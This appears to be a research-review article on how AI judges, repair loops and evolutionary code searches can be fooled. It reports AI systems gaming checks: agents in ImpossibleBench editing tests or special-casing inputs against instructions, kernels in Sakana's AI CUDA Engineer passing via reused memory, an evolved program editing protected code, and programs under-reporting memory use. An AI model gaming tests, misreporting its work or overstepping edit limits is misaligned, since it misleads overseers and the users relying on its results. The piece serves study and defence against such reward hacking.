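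The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. People often disagree about items of this kind, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the same judges also counted as only two effective votes when they compared pairs of AI responses.

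More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with three recent frontier models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) at picking the better of two responses. The frontier judges were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five open models. A majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, whereas it would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

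Errors correlated much less between frontier and open models, at 0.07. Combining six frontier judges with five open ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was still slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges alone, at 91.5%, because the open models were wrong much more often. Hossain and colleagues warn that effective votes measure how much independent information a panel holds and don't predict its accuracy.

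Correlation matters even more when a loop requires every judge to accept. In the coding example from the beginning, adding a second, independent check raised precision to 98%. If the two checks' false acceptances had a correlation of 0.2, precision would reach only 90%, and with a correlation of 0.56 only 79%, because the loop would keep finding incorrect outputs that pass both checks.

### How repair changes a plan

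When an AI judge rejects a plan, such as a worked solution or a sequence of tool calls, a model can use the judge's criticism to rewrite it. Each attempt then starts from the last one, so the filtering result for independent retries no longer applies.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe repair with two probabilities. A repair turns a wrong plan into a right one with probability a, and it turns a right plan into a wrong one with probability b. Let Q be the share of plans that are right, which Wu and colleagues call validity. If the system repairs every plan, validity in the next round is

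Q(1 − b) + (1 − Q)a.

Validity stops changing when the two flows balance, meaning that Qb = (1 − Q)a. This happens at Q = a/(a + b).

Suppose each forced repair fixes a wrong plan with probability a = 0.3 and breaks a right one with probability b = 0.1. Fixes and breaks then balance when 75% of plans are right. If 90% are right at the start, the first repair breaks 9% of all plans and fixes 3%, so validity falls to 84%. It falls to about 80% after the second repair and 78% after the third, with each round removing two-fifths of the remaining distance to 75%. If only 50% are right at the start, the same repairs raise validity to 60%, then 66%, and closer to 75% with each further round. Repair therefore lowers validity whenever more than 75% of plans start out right, even though the repairer is three times as likely to fix a wrong plan as to break a right one.

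Most practical loops repair only the plans that the judge rejects. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right plans and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 900 of them right, it rejects 90 right plans and 70 wrong ones. If repair breaks 9 of those right plans and fixes 21 of the wrong ones, validity rises from 90% to 91.2%. Now suppose a stricter judge accepts only 60% of right plans and the same 30% of wrong ones. It rejects 360 right plans, and repair breaks 36 of them while still fixing 21 wrong ones, so validity falls to 88.5%.

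In both cases, repair helps if fewer than 75% of the rejected plans are correct. Rejecting a correct output only uses up another attempt when retries are independent, but in a repair loop the revision can also make a correct plan wrong.

### Whether acceptance can rise while validity falls

Wu and colleagues warn that a judge's acceptance rate can keep rising while validity falls. If the judge votes on every current plan in each round, the share it accepts is

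f + (t − f)Q.

When t and f stay the same from round to round, acceptance changes by (t − f) times the change in validity. Any judge better than chance has t greater than f, so acceptance and validity rise and fall together. With a weak judge, t − f is small but positive, so a drop in validity still lowers acceptance, apart from chance variation, though too slightly for anyone to notice. Wu and colleagues say acceptance and validity can diverge if the judge is weak or if its error rates drift, but a weak judge isn't enough on its own.

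Drift can raise the judge's acceptance rate while validity falls. In the example where two forced repairs reduce validity from 90% to 80%, a judge that accepts 90% of right plans and 30% of wrong ones would accept 84% of plans before the repairs and 78% after. But if rewriting makes wrong plans more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 70% of them by the end, acceptance rises to 86%.

The loop's pass rate, by contrast, can only rise, because it counts every task on which the judge has accepted a plan so far. With the stricter judge above, one round of repair raises the pass rate from 57% to 80% while validity drops from 90% to 88.5%. This happens without drift, since the judge's error rates stay constant.

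In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the repairer replaced a correct answer with a wrong one that got more of the judge's votes. The first plan correctly calculated a payment of 75 dollars, based on one charge every 10 minutes, but got only four of eight votes. The repairer had a copy of the problem that said 17 minutes, and it changed the answer to 40 dollars. The judge, which had the original text, gave the wrong answer six votes. A judge with constant error rates could do this by chance, so the example isn't evidence of drift.

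### Judge scores and human scores

Researchers have to compare a judge's scores with a better standard over several rounds to detect drift. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) did this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* with 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a language model scored each essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it, for five rounds. Both copies had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human annotators then scored each version with that rubric. No annotator saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

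With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the edited essays much higher than the annotators did. In the last round, the annotators' scores fell while the judge's stayed level. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the other parts, the annotators' scores stopped improving after one round or fell in later rounds.

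Pan and colleagues suggest that the same shortcuts mislead the author and the judge because they are the same model, and that the edits move the essay towards text that both misjudge. One of their controls is evidence against this being the full explanation. A fresh copy of the judge that hadn't seen the earlier conversation also scored every essay, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays alone had been enough to mislead the model, the fresh copy should have inflated its scores too.

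The conversation seems to have changed how the judge scored. A judge that can see its earlier advice and the author's revisions may give higher scores for following that advice, though the experiment didn't test this. Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them saw more history than in the one-round case. This pattern is hard to explain, and it may not replicate because the study used only 23 original essays.

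The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old. Every essay also went through all five rounds, so the study shows how a judge's scores change during repair, but not how often a loop that stops at the first acceptance would return a worse essay.

A more recent study, *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used judges that took no part in the revisions. Claude Sonnet 4 turned a statistical analysis of rice yields on a Japanese farm into advice for farmers, then revised the advice ten times. Twelve crop scientists and 14 AI judges scored all 11 versions in random order. In both groups, the average score rose by about 30%, peaking after three or four revisions, and then declined. The crop scientists rated the final advice below the first draft.

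The judges scored every criterion too high, by 1.4 to 2.3 points. But they ranked the versions in much the same order as the scientists did, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.90, and they also detected the decline, so judges like these can help choose when to stop. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied only one series of revisions. Nothing in it pushed the model towards a judge's preferences, so the decline came from revision alone. Later versions became wordier and added cost advice that no data supported.

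The repair model can't produce this rise and fall if a and b are constant and add up to less than one, because validity then moves steadily towards the balance point. For validity to peak after three revisions, the rates have to change, for example because the easy improvements run out while each revision still risks damage.

A judge inside the loop can prevent some of this damage by discarding revisions that it doesn't prefer to the current answer. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), when a model revised its answers without this filter, the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. With the filter, the fourth version beat the original every time. That second result is hard to interpret because answers chosen by one AI judge will tend to be preferred by similar judges, whether or not people would agree.

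In one clear case, a loop that rewrote a prompt raised acceptance without improving the work. Vansh Wahi, an engineer, runs systems that review contracts and code, in which one model keeps revising another's instructions. One revision raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that the new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary and that the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before. In the terms used above, f rose while validity stayed flat. The evidence is one engineer's report on a private system, with no controlled comparison.

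### When to stop repairing

The repair model also gives a rule for stopping. If a plan has probability q of being right, one more repair fixes it with probability (1 − q)a and breaks it with probability qb. The repair is worth making only if q is less than a/(a + b), the same balance point as before. Wu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to estimate q from eight votes by an AI judge, and accept the plan once q reaches that threshold. To estimate a and b, they need up to 300 pairs of plans from before and after a repair, each plan marked right or wrong.

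The threshold varies widely. In an ordinary test on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B fixed 42% of wrong plans in the first round and broke 2% of right ones, so the threshold was 95%. Wu and colleagues built a stress test in which they changed a number or condition in the repairer's copy of each problem, while the judge and the final marking used the original. In that test, the same model fixed 32% of wrong plans and broke 79% of right ones, so the threshold was 29%. A plan that is 60% likely to be right is therefore worth repairing in the ordinary test but not in the stress test.

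In the stress test, a plan has a 70% chance of being right before any votes. A single vote accepts 82% of right plans and 36% of wrong ones. If the eight votes split four to four, the chance that the plan is right drops to 27%, just under the threshold, so the system repairs it. With five votes in favour, the chance is 75%, and the system accepts the plan. The calculation treats the votes as independent, but they all come from the same model, which also wrote the plan. If the model repeats its errors from vote to vote, q, the calculated chance that the plan is right, will be too close to 0 or 1.

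With the stopping rule, 72.2% of final answers in the stress test were right, compared with 11.6% after five forced repairs, a headline gain of 60.6 percentage points. But a system that made no repairs would have got 70.0% right, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. A simpler rule, which accepts any plan with more than half of the votes, got 69.0%. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from not forcing five repairs when most of the plans were already right and the repairer was working from the wrong problem.

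The table shows results from five of the settings, including the ordinary one.

| Model and repairer's problem text | No repair | Five forced repairs | Stopping rule | Keep-the-best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct text | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered text | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered text | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B, altered text | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
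| Llama-3-8B, altered text | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

When the repairer had the correct text, five forced repairs beat the stopping rule by three points. The size of the stopping rule's gain with damaged text depends on how much damage the experimenters built in, so a developer can't use it to predict results for a repairer that reads the right problem. A stress test is still useful for finding out how badly a loop can fail, and a real repairer may well work from an outdated or garbled specification.

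The model's constant rates are also only approximate. In the ordinary test, the first-round rates predict that about 94% of plans will be right after five forced repairs, but 87.5% were. The chance of fixing a wrong plan fell from about 42% in the first round to 3% in the fifth, presumably because the easy errors were fixed first. In the stress test, the rates predict that validity will settle at 29%, but it fell to 11.6%.

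Oddly, the stopping rule did better in the stress test with estimated error rates than with the true ones, which gave 69.4%. The estimates put the judge's false-acceptance rate 19 points too low. This probably made the rule trust favourable votes too much and accept plans sooner, which helped because the repairer broke most of the plans it changed. There were 0.72 repairs per problem on average with the estimated rates, compared with 0.89 with the true rates.

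With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the estimation errors went the other way. The judge accepted 39% of right plans and 36% of wrong ones, so its votes carried almost no information. The method estimated that it rejected 8% of right plans, but it rejected 61%. The rule therefore treated rejections as strong evidence that a plan was wrong and sent right plans to a repairer that broke 94% of them. The share of valid plans fell from 80.3% to 22.3%.

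For judges like this, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback that doesn't estimate any error rates. It keeps the best plan so far and replaces it only if a new plan gets at least five more votes out of eight. A first draft with four or more votes can never be replaced, so the fallback often returns the first draft, which is why its results are close to those of no repair in most settings. With Llama-3-8B it recovered 79.3%, 45 points better than returning the plan with the most votes. The fallback does worse where repair works, and in the ordinary test it scored 6.5 points lower than five forced repairs. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five votes by trying every value on the settings they report, so it may do slightly worse elsewhere.

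Another safeguard is to base the final decision on checks that criticism and persuasion can't influence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early system that rewrote an AI judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to an agreed set of scores. One revision replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the revision. A simple rule that every reply must contain a rating would have rejected it.

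In Wahi's later design, an AI judge reviews each proposed change, but a change that fails a mechanical check is rejected even if the judge approves it. The judge decides questions that mechanical rules can't settle, such as whether a new instruction states a general principle or only fits one case. After a rejection, the model that writes the changes keeps the judge's objections in its context for up to three attempts. Wahi acknowledges that this can teach the model to satisfy the judge instead of the task.

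## Evolutionary code search against an automatic scorer

An evolutionary code search revises a population of programs using a numerical score, whereas a repair loop revises one plan at a time using written criticism. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. A person supplies a few simple starting programs and a scorer, which is code that runs any program and returns a number. In each round, the system shows a language model some of the better-scoring programs and asks for modified versions. The scorer runs the new versions, and those with high scores become examples for later rounds.

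### How exploits spread and build up

Within a single round of an evolutionary search, a flaw can become at most 1/s times more common, where s is the chance that an attempt passes. This limit doesn't hold for the whole run, because each round's winners change what the model proposes next.

Suppose 1% of the first programs exploit a loophole in the scorer. The search is five times as likely to build on one of these as on any other program, and the modified versions keep the exploit. The odds that a program contains the exploit start at 1 to 99 and multiply by five each round. The share of programs with the exploit is about 5% after one round, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. If the search instead generated new programs independently each round and selected among them with the same fivefold preference, the share among those selected would stay at about 5%.

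The search can also build an exploit one change at a time. Suppose an exploit needs three changes, and each proposal has a 1% chance of making any given one. Independent attempts would produce all three together about once in a million tries. But if each change raises the score a little, the search can keep the first and add the others later, which takes about 100 attempts per change, or 300 in total. The search loses most of this advantage if the partial versions score no better than other programs.

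People use these searches because real improvements accumulate in the same way. Georgiev and colleagues found that a score that changes smoothly sometimes guided AlphaEvolve better than one that jumps. A smooth score can also reward partial exploits, however. GenProg's evolutionary search mostly lacked the guidance a smooth score provides.

One search discarded a valid program and kept an exploit. A language model stores information about the text it has read in a *KV cache*, and it needs a rule for which entries to drop when memory runs short. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for such rules with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. At iteration 1,264, the search produced a program that included changes to code that was supposed to stay fixed. The search had already discarded a program from iteration 1,073,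 on a different line of descent, that left this code intact. The researchers threw out the later program and reported the earlier one.

There is less evidence that exploits grow gradually over many generations. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined detailed records of such searches and found that on system-design tasks, the lines of descent were shallow and the searches often redid work they had already discarded. A single exploit that spreads quickly may therefore be the more common problem. Some tasks may not need evolutionary search. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling can often match it using a fraction of the tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In those cases, a developer can use best-of-n instead, which limits how common a flaw can become.

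### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searched for faster GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. Many AI researchers use ready-made kernels through a software library called PyTorch. For each of the 250 tasks in a benchmark called KernelBench, the system had to write a kernel that gave the same results as PyTorch in less time.

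The system first translated each PyTorch operation into a working kernel, using error messages to correct failed attempts. An evolutionary stage then tried to make the kernel faster. It showed language models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for new ones in batches of four.

In the company's report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the system matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. Press coverage focused on the few tasks with a reported speed-up of 50 times or more, with headlines such as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

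Users on X soon tested the kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle error in the code. Another user, main_horse, helped establish that some kernels were avoiding the correctness check.

Outsiders traced the problem to reused memory. A kernel's output could land in memory that still held earlier results, so a kernel could pass the check with correct answers it hadn't computed. A model could produce such a kernel by accident, since a bug that skipped most of the work would be enough, and would also make the kernel very fast. Unlike a loop that stops at the first pass, this search ranked passing kernels by speed, so it selected for the ones that skipped work.

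Sakana acknowledged the exploit in its report and said it had made the evaluation code more robust. The amended report says the exploit worked "in a small percentage of cases" and the statement quoted in the press said "in a number of cases", but neither gives a count.

### Large speed-ups on faulty tasks

A second problem was that many of the KernelBench tasks were themselves faulty, which stricter evaluation code couldn't fix. In September 2025, Sakana's researchers ran an improved search on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that the average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded nearly 90 contaminated tasks. If both figures are simple averages, the speed-up on the excluded tasks averaged about 5.2 times.

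Some of these tasks had outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer, or outputs that barely changed with the input. Most were excluded because a language model judged PyTorch's version inefficient or found redundant steps in it. A correct kernel can beat an inefficient baseline, so the drop from 3.13 to 1.49 doesn't mean the rest of the speed-up came from wrong kernels.

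The paper prints two kernels as examples. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, and runs 51 times as fast as the PyTorch version. It uses the obvious method, multiplying each row by one number, so the speed-up mostly reflects a slow baseline. The kernel also has a bug that writes zeros past the end of a row, and can overwrite part of the next one, when the number of columns isn't a multiple of 128. KernelBench tests each task with only one input configuration, which makes bugs like this easy to miss.

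The other kernel runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its task is to apply a convolution (a kind of weighted sum) to three-dimensional data, average the results down to one value per position, and apply softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the convolution has no effect on the output, and the kernel returns a constant. The constant is correct for every input, but the kernel still games the check because the benchmark is meant to find faster ways of doing real computations.

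The February report highlights four tasks from the benchmark's second level, where each task combines several operations. All four are on the later list of contaminated tasks. The table shows their speed-ups over PyTorch before and after the evolutionary stage.

| Task | After translation | After evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 3D convolution, normalisation, mean | 112 times | 85 times |
| 3D transposed convolution, mean, softmax | 59 times | 84 times |
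| Matrix product, sum, maximum, average | 11 times | 21 times |
| Matrix product, dropout, mean, softmax | 6.5 times | 7.2 times |

The evolutionary stage nearly doubled one speed-up, but most of the gain over PyTorch was there before it began. On these tasks, the faulty benchmark seems to matter more than any gradual build-up of exploits.

Sakana's replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting states. The search achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times on the benchmark's forward computations, which a trained network uses to produce an output. On two of the simpler tasks, kernels lost some of their speed on input sizes that the search hadn't used, but the gain carried over on a more complex task.

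### Loopholes in mathematical scorers

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involve finding an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote in a blog post (reproduced on neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*) that the system was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code. Some exploits used degenerate solutions, and others took advantage of scorers that were too forgiving of approximate solutions. For example, if a scorer had to confirm that a function is positive everywhere but checked it only at certain points, a function that dipped below zero between those points could pass. The system also found ways to exploit scorers that relied on answers from a cheap language model.

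The first problem they tried shows how this happens. It concerns the area under the product of a function and a copy of itself shifted sideways by a distance between 0 and 1. The goal is to find how large the smallest area over all these shifts can be, relative to the square of the area under the original function. Mathematicians had already proved that the answer lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the areas by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. If a function varies wildly between those points, the estimate can be far from the true area. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited this and got an impossibly high score.

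For related problems, the team allowed only step functions, which are flat except for jumps at regular intervals. The area under the product then changes linearly between consecutive multiples of the step width, so a scorer can find its largest or smallest value by checking a finite list of positions, and the exploit no longer works. The search improved on the best known solutions, lowering the upper bound on a constant in one problem from 1.5099 to 1.5032 and raising a lower bound in another from 0.889 to 0.961. The researchers say they would use the same approach if they returned to the first problem, but they have not done so, so it has no direct before-and-after comparison.

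The proved limit of 0.411 made the exploit obvious. On an open problem, an exploit that improved the record by a tenth of a percent would look like a discovery. This matters because AlphaEvolve's gains were mostly small. By Quanta Magazine's count in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it made slight improvements on 23 of the 67 problems, matched the best known result on 36, and fell short on the rest.

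One of those improvements concerns the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 to 593 spheres. The scorer added up the overlaps between spheres, so a valid arrangement would score exactly zero. Because computers round most numbers, a search often can't reach exactly zero. The team brought the total down to about 10⁻²⁰, which is small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby. A scorer that ignored overlaps of a thousandth would reward arrangements with too many spheres.

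*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a project that kept this kind of verification separate from the search. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best upper bound on the exponent ω. AlphaEvolve modified a program that ran for about five hours and returned a bound, and each later program started from the best solution its parent had found. The researchers then rounded the final solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly, replacing each logarithm with a fraction chosen so that the error couldn't make the bound too low. A program that exploited rounding errors could still have wasted search time, but it couldn't have led to a false final bound.

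Google DeepMind (2026) credits AlphaEvolve with helping to solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and with improving lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that must appear in any large enough network. Georgiev and colleagues think experts could have found some of their AlphaEvolve results by conventional means, but AlphaEvolve usually took only a few hours to set up for a new problem.

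### Repairing the scorer and screening the winners

In the KV cache project, two evolved programs were supposed to return only the most important cache entries, up to a fixed limit, but both returned every entry. The scorer had never checked how many entries a program returned. The researchers added that check, corrected one line in each program and reran the full test.

A loophole that adds only a little to the score is harder to notice than one that produces a 100-fold speed-up, because a small gain looks plausible. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for better rules for managing a computer's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. After 50 rounds, the new rules appeared to beat a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%. Part of that gain came from programs that under-reported how much extra memory they used for their own records, which the scorer didn't verify.

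Repairing the scorer also closes only the loopholes that someone has found, as with the strengthened tests for GenProg. A more systematic approach is to withhold some tests from the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for GPU kernels and other algorithms, with three frontier models and thousands of runs. It compares the scores that the agents optimise with their programs' results on held-out tasks, which can reveal a gap even if nobody knows which loophole caused it.

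Another option is to screen programs during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system called Vesper, in which a separate AI agent reads the code of every program that passes evaluation and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents, so they don't multiply from round to round. The reviewing agent is itself a check that can make mistakes, though, and an exploit it misses can still spread.

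Screening can also wait until the search is over. For *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), researchers outside Sakana wanted to compare their own kernels with the company's archive of about 30,000. For each task, they reviewed Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel and, if it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. Starting with the fastest kernels makes sense because a search for speed will concentrate its exploits there. But by then the search may already have used most of its budget refining those exploits.

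### What the records show about intent

The rule that selects programs has no intent in the sense defined at the start, but the language model that proposes them might. Tao describes the system as good at finding exploits. This could be because the model looks for them, or because it makes varied mistakes and the search keeps the ones that raise the score.

The kernel that returns a constant contains a comment that softmax of a single value is "always 1.0", so whichever model wrote the comment had noticed the shortcut. The comment doesn't establish intent, because a programmer simplifying a formula in good faith might write the same thing. It also doesn't show that the model knew the benchmark was meant to produce a faster convolution. And the model that produced the final kernel may have copied the comment from a parent kernel.

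The other cases are just as ambiguous. OpenEvolve's standard prompt asks the model to suggest improvements to the program but doesn't mention the markers that show which code it may change, so the model that edited the protected code may not have known it was off limits. In the *Vulcan* search, the model consistently under-reported its memory use. If it was already doing so in the first round, before it had any high-scoring examples to copy, carelessness would be a likelier explanation than selection.

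The earlier test for intent, replacing the check to see whether the generator's outputs change, needs modification here because a different scorer would pick different parents, and those would lead even a model that takes no account of the scorer to write different programs. A fairer test would restart the search from a saved round with the same parents and vary only what the model is told about the scorer. If exploits become rarer when the model can't see the scorer's code, the model was probably using that code to find them. If they appear just as often, the parents or the model's ordinary habits are the better explanation.

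This test requires the full prompt for each proposal, including the parents, and every variant the model wrote, including those the search discarded. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* provides much of this in EvoTrace, a set of search records with complete source code and the means to replay individual steps. The model's written reasoning would also help. If the model noted that the scorer never counts the returned entries and then wrote a program that returns them all, that would be strong evidence of intent. If it wrote no such note, that would be weaker evidence against intent, because models don't always write down what influenced them.

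## Coding agents facing tests that reject correct solutions

If a coding agent's tests reject every correct solution, any program that passes them must be wrong. Precision, the share of passing solutions that are correct, is tp/(tp + f(1 − p)), where p is the chance that an attempt is correct, t is the chance that a correct solution passes, and f is the chance that a wrong one passes. Here t is zero, so precision is zero however rarely the tests accept a wrong solution. Extra attempts can only replace failures with wrong solutions that pass.

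Tests that accept only a few correct solutions can be nearly as harmful as tests that accept none. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task are correct (p = 0.5) and the tests accept only 2% of the wrong ones (f = 0.02).

| Correct solutions that pass (t) | Precision | Average attempts needed for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 2 |
| 50% | 96% | 4 |
| 20% | 91% | 9 |
| 5% | 71% | 29 |
| 1% | 33% | 67 |
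| 0% | 0% | 100 |

Wrong solutions pass at the same rate in every row, so precision falls only because fewer correct solutions pass. It falls slowly at first because a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by t/f, and t starts far above f. Once t drops below f, a passing solution is less likely to be correct than one picked at random. In the 1% row, the probabilities are 33% and 50%.

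### Tasks altered so that no correct solution passes

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created coding tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. They took hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, the model changed a single expected value, so a test might require 3 where the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, it repeated an existing check with a different expected value, so the same input had to give two different results.

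To make sure the SWE-bench alterations worked, the researchers ran the developers' fix and an empty patch against the new tests, and removed any task where either one passed. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. The 103 LiveCodeBench tasks had no standard solutions, so the researchers didn't check them this way.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to change them and to stop if they found a flawed one. They could submit up to ten times, and after each failure they learned which tests had failed. Because the tests rejected correct solutions, the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

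On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 also passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, where it had no tools. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for a tested input, or that behaved inconsistently so that contradictory checks could both pass.

More capable models generally passed more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed less often than the older Sonnet 3.7. Agents were also more likely to pass the impossible version of a task if the original was easy. A shortage of correct programs can't explain this pattern, though it does explain why wrong passes were more common on hard HumanEval tasks.

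Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting versions, where all of the extra passes were wrong. These figures probably understate the effect of feedback, since an agent could already run the tests before its first submission.

#### Changing the instructions or hiding the tests

The researchers tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5's pass rate ranged from 92% down to 1%, and o3's from over 85% down to 33%. On the original tasks, changing the instructions made no significant difference.

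Under the loosest instructions, a model can't follow both requests, so a pass may only mean that it prioritized the tests. But the second-loosest instructions didn't ask for the tests to pass, and both models still passed more than 85% of the time. The instructions mattered less on SWE-bench tasks, where looser wording raised GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

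Letting agents stop and ask a person for help lowered GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only kept agents from editing them but not from using other shortcuts. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks.

The result with hidden tests gives a rough idea of how often selection could produce a pass if agents didn't tailor their code to the tests. If an agent that couldn't see the tests had a 1 in 200 chance of passing an impossible task, ten independent attempts would give it a 5% chance, and it would need about 155 attempts to match GPT-5's 54%. So most of these agents' passes came from writing different code when they could see the tests, not from selection among accidental passes.

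### The same fault in real benchmarks

Benchmarks contain tests that reject correct solutions by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 independent attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

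In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required specific implementation details that the task description left open. For example, the tests for one change to pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what it does. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for additional features. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the developers' change had fixed three, and the tests covered all of them. The other seven had miscellaneous issues.

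OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found faults in 82 of them, or 59.4%. It chose tasks that models often fail, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, but the audit didn't check the other 362 for faults. In its study of project maintainers, METR had assumed that the benchmark never rejects a patch that a maintainer would accept, because human screening had probably removed most tests that reject such patches. Given the faults OpenAI found, some of the patches METR counted as failures may have been good enough to merge.

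GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning included a detail from the release notes of Django, a web framework: a later version had this parameter. A patch that passes this way can be correct, so the pass isn't necessarily gaming. But it means that t is higher for a model that has seen the real fix during training, and that a retry loop using these tests would select a remembered fix over an equally good original one.

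#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of these tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 (27.4%) to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. Some were broken mainly because their tests accept incomplete work. These made up 4.1% of all tasks in the first review and 9.4% in the second. The remaining broken tasks, 23% to 25% of all tasks, mainly had an overly strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading description, any of which can make correct work fail.

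According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one task's description asked for one space in a piece of text, while the hidden test required two. Tasks in *ImpossibleBench* contain the same kind of conflict between description and test.

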